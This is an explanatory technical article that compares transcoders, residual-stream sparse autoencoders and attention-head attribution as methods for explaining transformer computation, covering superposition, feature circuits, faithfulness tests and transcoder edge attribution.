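# Transcoders, residual-stream sparse autoencoders and attention-head attribution compared as explanations of transformer computation

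## What happens inside a transformer block, and what counts as explaining it

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Training sets the network's weights, but nobody writes down the procedure the trained network uses to make a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the weights and from the numbers the network computes on particular texts. Their tools include sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, transcoders, and attribution to attention heads. These methods explain different parts of the same architecture, so comparing them requires describing the architecture first.

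### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, or transformer blocks, each of which has an attention step followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that the vector at any depth is a running sum. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the sum as

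$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of the attention step and the MLP in layer $i$. This running vector is the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. After the last layer, one more matrix turns it into logits.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to a late layer is a sum of identifiable contributions from earlier ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the consequences in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Multiplying the output weights of an early component by the input weights of a later one gives a "virtual weight" that connects the two directly, however many layers lie between them. The stream also has no preferred axes. If the whole space is rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to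 it, the model behaves exactly as before, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful. The stream must also carry the results of far more neurons than it has dimensions. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers have had 100 times as many.

Each component rescales the stream before reading it. Many current models do this by dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size. This step is nonlinear because the divisor depends on the whole vector.

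### Attention heads

The attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and it first computes a score between position $i$ and each position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

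(Implementations usually also divide by a constant, the square root of the head's dimension.) A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head writes a weighted copy of what it finds at the earlier positions:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices appear only in two products. $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the core of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended position. The table of weights $A$ is the head's attention pattern.

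Elhage and colleagues observed an error in one-layer models that shows how separate the QK and OV circuits are. If a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit turns an attended "keep" into higher scores for "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output depends only on the source token, so the same head must also raise the scores for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

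### MLPs

An MLP moves nothing between positions. It transforms the vector at each position separately, and in a standard transformer the MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters. The original form has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ between them, for instance ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\phi(W_{in}\,x)$$

Each entry of $\phi(W_{in}x)$ is the activation of one neuron, and the matching column of $W_{out}$ is the direction in which that neuron writes. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried a gated form with three matrices:

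$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{down}\big(\phi(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer is a SwiGLU when $\phi(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$, a function known as Swish or SiLU. At equal parameters and computation, it lowered held-out log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 1.677 for the ReLU version to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it mainly to faster optimisation and describes SwiGLU as the default block in modern language models. Llama-3 and Qwen3 use SwiGLU, and Gemma-2 uses a close variant, according to *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025).

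A neuron in a gated MLP consists of three vectors: a row of $W_{gate}$, a row of $W_{up}$ and a column of $W_{down}$ (*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, 2026). Its activation is a product of two separate readings of the residual stream. The MLP's output is still a sum over neurons of each activation times a fixed direction, so the difficult part is explaining how the activations arise.

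### Superposition, and the trouble with neurons and heads

Neurons and attention heads are already part of the architecture, so explaining a computation in terms of them would need no additional tools. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

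Superposition is the leading explanation of why this happens. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a network represents a property of its input, called a feature, as a direction in its vector space, and the feature's strength as the length along that direction. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates some confusion among them. One experiment trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept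 all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 makes its absent neighbour read as cos 72°, about 0.31, which a threshold can filter out. But when two features that are not neighbours occur together, the absent feature between them reads 0.62, while the two present features read only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse enough that such collisions are rare. In a layer with preferred axes, such as the neurons of an MLP, features packed this tightly cannot each have their own axis, so polysemantic neurons result. These results were proven for small networks on synthetic data, and *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

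A similar objection applies to attention heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do not use whole heads or whole MLP blocks as units because these components play "a multitude of unrelated roles" across the range of text a model processes. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) do label individual heads, but only by their role on the prompt being studied, and they do not expect the labels to hold in general.

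The case against neurons has since weakened. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for its choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 MLP neurons accounted for nearly all of it, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are not neurons and have no privileged axes. Switching to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Most of this evidence comes from templated sentences about grammatical number, and it concerns how few neurons account for a behaviour, not whether each neuron has one readable meaning. Polysemanticity is still a reason to distrust a neuron's label, but it no longer justifies assuming that circuits cannot be made of neurons.

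### Features, L0, FVU and the error term

If features are directions and only a few are present at a time, one can try to learn the directions from data. A sparse dictionary does this. It writes an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_k$ is a learned direction and each $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, which is zero for nearly all $k$ on any given token. From here on, "feature" means one such unit of a learned dictionary. Whether it matches anything the model itself uses is an empirical matter. An encoder computes the activations from an input vector, typically with a matrix, a bias and a ReLU-like threshold, and training rewards accurate reconstruction while penalising activity.

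Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of features active at a token; in the dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues it is on the order of a hundred. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, measures how badly the reconstruction $\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon$ misses:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that always returned the mean would score 1. Allowing more features to be active generally improves the fit, so an FVU tells little without the L0 at which it was reached.

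The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the error term. Running the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ discards $\varepsilon$, so later layers receive an input that differs from the true one. Adding $\varepsilon$ back restores the model's behaviour exactly, but the computation then includes a component that has no interpretation.

### Attribution through linear steps

With features as units, the next task is to state how much one of them contributed to another. In a linear step this is easy. If the input to a target feature $t$, before its threshold, is a weighted sum of source activations,

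$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

then source $s$ contributed $a_s w_{s\to t}$, its activation times the weight. A source active at 4 with a weight of 0.5 contributed 2. The contributions add up to the total, apart from any constant bias, and removing the source changes the total by exactly its contribution. For two features at the same position joined only by the residual stream, the weight is the dot product of the direction $d_s$ that the source writes and the direction $e_t$ that the target's encoder reads. If a head carries the source from position $j$ to position $i$, the weight is $A_{ij}\, e_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_s$. The total weight between two features sums all such paths.

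This way of dividing credit fails at nonlinear steps. For example, if a neuron outputs $\max(0, z-5)$ and two features each add 3 to $z$, the output is 1. Removing either feature brings the output to 0, which suggests that each contributes 1. But the derivative is 1, so multiplying activation by derivative gives each feature a contribution of 3. The two methods would agree on a linear step, but here there is no natural way to divide the credit. The problem can be worse with softmax. Elhage and colleagues noted in the 2021 paper that when a head attends almost entirely to one position, its softmax is saturated and the derivative is close to zero, so a gradient method assigns little credit to the information that determined where the head attended.

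One remedy is to run the model on a prompt, record the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and then freeze them, treating them as constants. In a model without MLPs, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. Arora and colleagues extend the method to gated MLPs by freezing the sigmoid inside the SiLU. The gate is still multiplied by a second reading of the residual stream. Multiplying activation by gradient would credit each factor with the entire product, counting it twice, so they halve the gradient there.

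The other remedy is to replace the nonlinear part. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the path from one of its features to a later one passes only through residual connections and frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues combine the two remedies in this way. In either case, freezing means that the resulting weights hold for only one prompt. Freezing attention patterns also leaves the QK circuit out of the explanation while keeping the OV circuit, so we learn what a head carried but not why it attended where it did.

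### Three tests of an explanation

An explanation built this way can be right to different degrees. The weakest requirement is output faithfulness, that the explanation reproduces the model's outputs. For a circuit, a small set of units supposed to account for a behaviour, Arora and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

each term averaged over a dataset. Here $m$ is the behaviour of interest, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verb form. $m(M)$ is its value in the intact model, $m(C)$ its value when every unit outside the circuit sits at its average activation, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when all units do. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone carries the behaviour.

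Matching outputs are not evidence for an explanation if the method guarantees the match. When Ameisen and colleagues study a prompt, they add the error terms back into their replacement model, so its outputs match the original model's exactly, whatever its features do. They therefore rely on interventions. If feature A drives feature B, as an explanation might propose, then clamping A to zero in the original model should change B in a predictable way, and that prediction can fail. In their experiments, the results generally agreed qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations.

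The most demanding requirement is that the explanation takes the same steps as the model. Olah (2025) calls this mechanistic faithfulness in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* and gives the example of sorting algorithms, which can work in completely different ways and still return the same list. Ameisen and colleagues use the same term for agreement between the explanation and the model under perturbation, but a worked case shows why it helps to keep the two meanings apart.

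Insertion sort and merge sort both turn the list 4, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and they return the same result for any other ordering of those numbers, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. Their intermediate steps differ. Insertion sort takes one number at a time and slides it into place among those already sorted, so just before its last insertion, memory holds 2, 3, 4, 1. Merge sort sorts the two halves and then merges them, so just before the final merge, memory holds 3, 4, 1, 2. If we pause each program at that point, swap the first two entries in memory and let it finish, insertion sort returns 1, 3, 2, 4 and merge sort returns 1, 2, 4, 3. The swap reveals the difference only because it happens in the middle of the computation, and an intervention test can miss such differences if nobody tries an intervention that exposes them.

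Olah adds that if two sorting algorithms had to match in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. A similar constraint applies to transcoders, since each must predict the true output of its MLP. A transcoder can still compute that output in a different way from the MLP, and Olah constructs a small example in which one does. Sparse autoencoders are less likely to misrepresent the computation in this way because they model what an activation contains, not how the model computed it.

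A residual-stream sparse autoencoder takes as input the vector passed between layers, and it leaves the model's computation unchanged unless a researcher substitutes its reconstruction for that vector. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and replaces the MLP's computation with a sparse one. Attention-head attribution uses the attention patterns and outputs of the model's own heads without replacing the heads, though it often holds the patterns fixed.

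## Residual-stream sparse autoencoders and what they read

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input while keeping nearly all of that layer at zero. For a residual-stream SAE, the input $x$ is the running vector at one token position after some chosen layer. In the standard form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, the encoder and decoder are

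$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all activations, weighted by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how strongly training favours sparsity. Row $k$ of $W_{enc}$ is the direction that feature $k$ detects, and column $k$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction $d_k$ that it contributes to the reconstruction. Training holds these columns at length 1. Otherwise, halving every activation and doubling every column would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

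The penalty increases with the size of activations as well as their number, which makes the reconstruction too small. If one feature accounts for the whole input, so that $x = a\,d$, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is minimized at $f = a - \lambda/2$ instead of $f = a$. Two common variants avoid this bias. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and passes any activation above it unchanged.

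### A sum without signatures

Because the residual stream is a running sum, feature $k$ of an SAE placed after layer $i$, with encoder direction $e_k$, receives (before the threshold, and leaving out the bias)

$$e_k^\top r^{(i)} = e_k^\top r^{(0)} + \sum_{j \le i} e_k^\top a^{(j)} + \sum_{j \le i} e_k^\top m^{(j)}$$

Suppose a feature for plural subjects receives a total input of 6. The embedding may have supplied all of it, or an attention head in layer 3 may have supplied 4 and the MLP in layer 5 the other 2. The SAE receives only the total, so the feature's activation is the same in both cases. An active feature is evidence that some information is present at that depth, but it doesn't show which component put it there.

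A researcher can record each component's output and compute the terms one by one. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds this decomposition into the dictionaries by training SAEs on the embedding, attention outputs and MLP outputs of GPT-2. The stream is then a sum of features of known origin plus error terms. This identifies which component wrote a feature, but not how the component computed it.

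### Edges between features

To get from features to computation, researchers ask how a feature at one layer affects a feature at the next. The usual tool is the gradient. Take a source feature $s$ that writes direction $d_s$ into the stream $r$, and a target feature $t$ in the SAE one layer later. Leave out attention and normalisation, so that the layer adds only $\mathrm{MLP}(r)$. The target's input before its threshold, $h_t$, then changes with the source's activation at the rate

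$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial f_s} = e_t^\top d_s + e_t^\top J(r)\, d_s, \qquad J(r) = W_{out}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(W_{in}\,r)\big)\,W_{in}$$

The first term is the direct route along the residual stream and is the same on every prompt. The second term is the route through the MLP. $J(r)$ is the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input at one data point. It contains the slope $\phi'$ of each neuron. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, which depends on the rest of the text.

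In the earlier example, a neuron outputs $\max(0, z-5)$, and activation times gradient gives each of two features a contribution of 3. On a prompt where only the first feature is present, $z$ is 3 and the slope is 0, so the first feature's edge vanishes even though neither the features nor the weights have changed. An edge through an MLP is thus a local derivative, and it describes only the prompt used to compute it. In a gated MLP the slopes vary continuously, so the edge differs from token to token even when the same neurons are active.

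Ge and colleagues say they replace MLPs with transcoders for this reason. Transcoder features connect to earlier features through weights that stay constant across inputs.

### Sparse feature circuits

The most complete use of SAE gradients is in an earlier paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method for finding circuits made of SAE features and tried it on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The final version (Marks and colleagues, 2025) added Gemma-2-2B.

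For Pythia, they trained SAEs on the embeddings and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as its input has dimensions. For Gemma, they used existing JumpReLU SAEs for the same sites, except the embeddings.

The method starts from a pair of prompts and a number $m$ computed from the model's output. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The importance of a feature $a$ is its indirect effect, the change in $m$ when the model runs on the first prompt but $a$ takes its value from the second:

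$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{clean} \mid a = a_{patch}\big) - m(x_{clean})$$

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every feature. The cheapest approximation, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient of $m$ by the change in $a$, and covers all features with two forward passes and one backward pass. Marks and colleagues found it accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the effects. They therefore used integrated gradients, which average the gradient at ten points between the two values of $a$:

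$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\Big|_{\alpha a_{clean} + (1-\alpha) a_{patch}} \cdot \big(a_{patch} - a_{clean}\big), \qquad N = 10$$

Edges get a similar score. Those between residual streams of neighbouring layers need a correction, because part of the effect runs through attention and MLP features that have edges of their own. For a source $u$, a target $t$ and intermediate nodes $c$, the score is

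$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial t}\Big(\frac{\partial t}{\partial u} - \sum_c \frac{\partial t}{\partial c}\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial u}\Big)\big(u_{patch} - u_{clean}\big)$$

The circuit consists of the nodes and edges whose scores exceed chosen thresholds.

Error terms enter as nodes in the same graph. When running the model, Marks and colleagues replace each activation with its features plus its error, which leaves every number unchanged but lets software compute a gradient for each part. They hold the error constant when differentiating. If the program instead defined it as $x - \hat{x}$, raising a feature would raise $\hat{x}$ and lower the error by the same amount, so every feature's gradient would be zero. In the 2024 version, they report that the errors account for 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations. An error node is a whole vector at a token position, so it can carry far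 more than one feature.

The main test was subject–verb agreement in four sentence structures. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" calls for "have". About 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia, and about 500 in Gemma. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of it. These scores cover only the later two thirds of each circuit, because early nodes respond to particular words, which differed between the training and test sentences. Removing a few nodes from the full model destroyed its performance, even with every error node left in place. Removing the residual-stream errors also severely disrupted the model, while removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. Later layers receive everything through the residual stream, so they all lose whatever an SAE there fails to reconstruct.

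Later work has weakened the comparison with neurons. Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate axis of an activation vector as a neuron, so the correction by Arora and colleagues applies to their comparison.

To read a circuit by hand, Marks and colleagues had to cut it down further. For agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like …"), they labelled 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21. In both models, some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms. Both circuits also use features that detect the clause's boundaries to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The algorithm is plausible, but the labelled circuits account for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

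In their other experiment, they trained a classifier on the models' activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then computed the classifier's feature circuit, inspected each feature, and zeroed those they judged irrelevant to the profession, a procedure they call SHIFT. This removed 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. The table gives accuracies (%) on a balanced set of biographies, where a classifier that ignores gender should predict gender about half the time. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

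| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Concept Bottleneck Probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
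| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With SHIFT and retraining on the same biased data, both classifiers performed almost as well as one trained on balanced labels. The neurons in the table did worse, even though Marks and colleagues gave them an unfair advantage by using the balanced labels to choose them. Concept Bottleneck Probing is a stronger baseline that trains a classifier on the similarity between the model's vector and a set of concept vectors, without any SAE. On Gemma, it beat SHIFT alone but not SHIFT with retraining. The result is good evidence that a person can find and remove a recognisable cue by reading feature labels, but it comes from one dataset and one cue, and labels may differ between annotators.

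Marks and colleagues also automated the search by clustering text from a large corpus into thousands of narrow behaviours and computing a circuit for each. The circuit for one cluster, on continuing numbered sequences, combined features that produce the next item in a series with features that copy an item that followed the same word earlier.

Circuit research has since moved largely to transcoders. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that finds transcoder circuits from a single prompt in models of up to 14 billion parameters, where earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. They chose transcoder circuits over SAE circuits because the edges in transcoder circuits are more accurate. They describe gradient estimates like those of Marks and colleagues as faster than ablating each feature in turn but lower in quality.

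### Are the features the model's own variables?

A feature can have a readable label and a causal effect without being a quantity the model computes with. There is no list of the model's true variables to check features against, so any evidence that a feature is one of them is indirect.

One way to test SAEs is to see whether their features make concepts easier to find. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines, including logistic regression, used the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, once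 with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two picks on test data.

When data were plentiful and balanced, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average gain when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong, although a good basis should help most when data are poor. When the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

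This is only mild evidence against the features being a privileged basis, because a probe on the raw vector can also use the information that the SAE leaves in its error term. Probing accuracy is also a loose measure of whether a concept has its own unit. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) probed for 1,500 two-word phrases, and MLP neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect. Yet the text that most strongly activated the selected neuron almost never contained the phrase, compared with 75.6% of the time for transcoder features.

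Disagreement between training runs is more damaging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared in an SAE with about 32,000 features on an MLP of Pythia 160M, and 30% in one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they used nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

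Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well. Its counterpart in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss features that are meaningful to people.

How much the runs disagree depends on the training setup. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries had found over 90% overlap. Longer training raised the overlap, and larger dictionaries lowered it. Most of these measurements come from SAEs on MLP outputs. Residual-stream SAEs agreed less than MLP SAEs in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia. Shabalin and Piotrowski offer a possible reason for the difference. Among transcoders with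 32,000 features, about 7,600 of the 9,800 features that recurred in another seed matched single MLP neurons. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so separate runs may be less likely to learn the same directions.

A third line of evidence is that the sparsity penalty can create exceptions in what features represent. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a feature for each concept must activate both on text about pigs. It can activate just one by folding "mammal" into the pig feature and keeping a second feature for mammals other than pigs. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate this effect, called feature absorption, with a feature that appears to mean "starts with S" but fails to activate on an arbitrary 5% of such words. The exceptions arise because they make the SAE's code sparser, and nothing suggests that the model itself makes them.

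Better scores on the training objective do not fix this problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight measures. SAEs with better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require the small ones to reconstruct the input alone. They reconstructed slightly worse than the other kinds but scored best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, and their lead grew with dictionary size. On several of the tasks, simple methods without an SAE beat all the SAEs.

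Paulo and Belrose propose treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space, one among several. This view is persuasive because a useful basis need not be unique. Removing a vector's component along some direction has a definite effect on the model, whether or not another dictionary would have divided the vector differently. SHIFT needed features that a person could recognise as being about gender, and a different set might have worked equally well.

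Claims that a model lacks a feature are harder to support. Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. But if an SAE trained with a second seed finds interpretable features that the first one missed, a feature's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. A related problem is that two dictionaries can yield different circuits for the same behaviour, both faithful to the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) addresses part of this by testing whether removing matched features has similar effects on the output, separately from how closely their directions agree. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

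### Open suites

Few researchers now train their own SAEs for circuit work. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, and Llama Scope provides TopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Karvonen and colleagues also released a collection, which is useful for comparing architectures because they are all trained on the same models and layers. Every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from its makers, so features in neighbouring layers may resemble each other partly for that reason.

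Gemma Scope 2 extends the coverage to Gemma 3, and Neuronpedia, a site for browsing features, dates it to December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for all layers and sub-layers of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the SAEs use Matryoshka training, and each SAE for a pretrained model has a version fine-tuned for the corresponding chat model. The suite also includes cross-layer transcoders, so researchers can now compare SAEs and transcoders on the same model without training either. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the DeepMind team says it has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as SAEs.

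## Transcoders and the MLP they replace

A gradient edge between two SAE features depends on the slopes of all the MLP neurons between them, and those slopes change with the text. A transcoder removes the MLP from the path. It is a sparse network that learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so a researcher can run it in the MLP's place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

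$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

and train it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f \rVert_1$$

A transcoder's loss differs from an SAE's only in its target, which is the MLP's output for $x$ instead of $x$ itself. Each transcoder feature therefore has an encoder direction $e_k$ in the MLP's input space and a decoder direction $d_k$ in its output space. The feature describes a small step of computation, which adds some $d_k$ if $e_k$ is present in the stream, whereas an SAE feature describes something an activation contains.

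A transcoder is a ReLU MLP with one hidden layer, but it is much wider than the MLP it replaces, and most of its hidden units are inactive on any given input. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features, while each of the model's MLPs has 3,072 neurons and its residual stream has 768 dimensions. More recent transcoders are larger. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses Qwen-3 transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. Both sets take the MLP's input after normalisation, so they don't have to learn that step. Both are also per-layer transcoders, which write only at the layer of the MLP they replace, whereas cross-layer transcoders can also write to later layers.

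### Where the idea came from

Dunefsky and colleagues credit two earlier proposals that no one had explored in detail. One is the "MLP stretcher" in a 2023 code repository by Li, Marks and Mueller. The other is in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where Templeton, Batson and colleagues suggest training a sparse network to predict activations at a later point in the model instead of reproducing those at the same point. They describe three versions. One predicts the MLP's neuron activations from their values before the nonlinearity, one predicts the MLP's output from the residual stream, and one predicts the output of the attention step. Researchers now call the second version a transcoder.

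The two MLP versions produced interpretable features, but Templeton and colleagues could not yet say whether these were better or worse than SAE features. They saw circuit analysis as the main benefit. A transcoder's input weights multiply directly with what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, and its output weights with what later components read.

Ge and colleagues used this property to build circuits in GPT-2. Like the original MLP, a transcoder contains a nonlinearity (a ReLU), but they argue that this one is acceptable because it acts on units that a person can interpret. Each nonlinearity in a transcoder belongs to one feature and only determines whether, and how strongly, that feature is active, whereas those in an ordinary MLP lie between the features that a researcher wants to connect.

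### Splitting an edge into two factors

Take a target feature $t$ in the transcoder of some late layer. Before its threshold, it receives

$$h_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, e_t^\top r + b_t$$

where $r$ is the residual stream at that position and $\sigma$ is the divisor of the normalisation step. The stream is a sum, so the output $m$ of an earlier MLP contributes $e_t^\top m / \sigma$. Now replace that MLP with its transcoder. Apart from a constant, its output becomes $\sum_s f_s\, d_s$, and the contribution becomes

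$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_s f_s\,\big(d_s^\top e_t\big)$$

Each source feature $s$ thus has its own term. Leaving out $\sigma$, Dunefsky and colleagues write it as a product of two factors:

$$\underbrace{f_s}_{\text{input-dependent}} \times \underbrace{d_s^\top e_t}_{\text{input-invariant}}$$

Only the activation $f_s$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once the transcoders are trained, so a researcher can compute it without running the model. If an attention head carries the source from position $j$ to position $i$, the attention weight $A_{ij}$ multiplies $f_s$ in the input-dependent factor, and the fixed factor becomes $e_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_s$.

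The result depends on four conditions. The target feature must be active, because a feature below its threshold outputs zero whatever its input. The normalisation divisor must be held fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate it on each prompt from the length of the vector before and after normalisation. The divisor varies between tokens, but all the direct edges into a target at one position share it, so their ranking depends only on activations and fixed weights. For edges through attention, the attention weights must also be held fixed, so the analysis leaves out the QK circuit. The transcoder must also closely approximate the MLP, because its error reaches the target too and no feature accounts for it.

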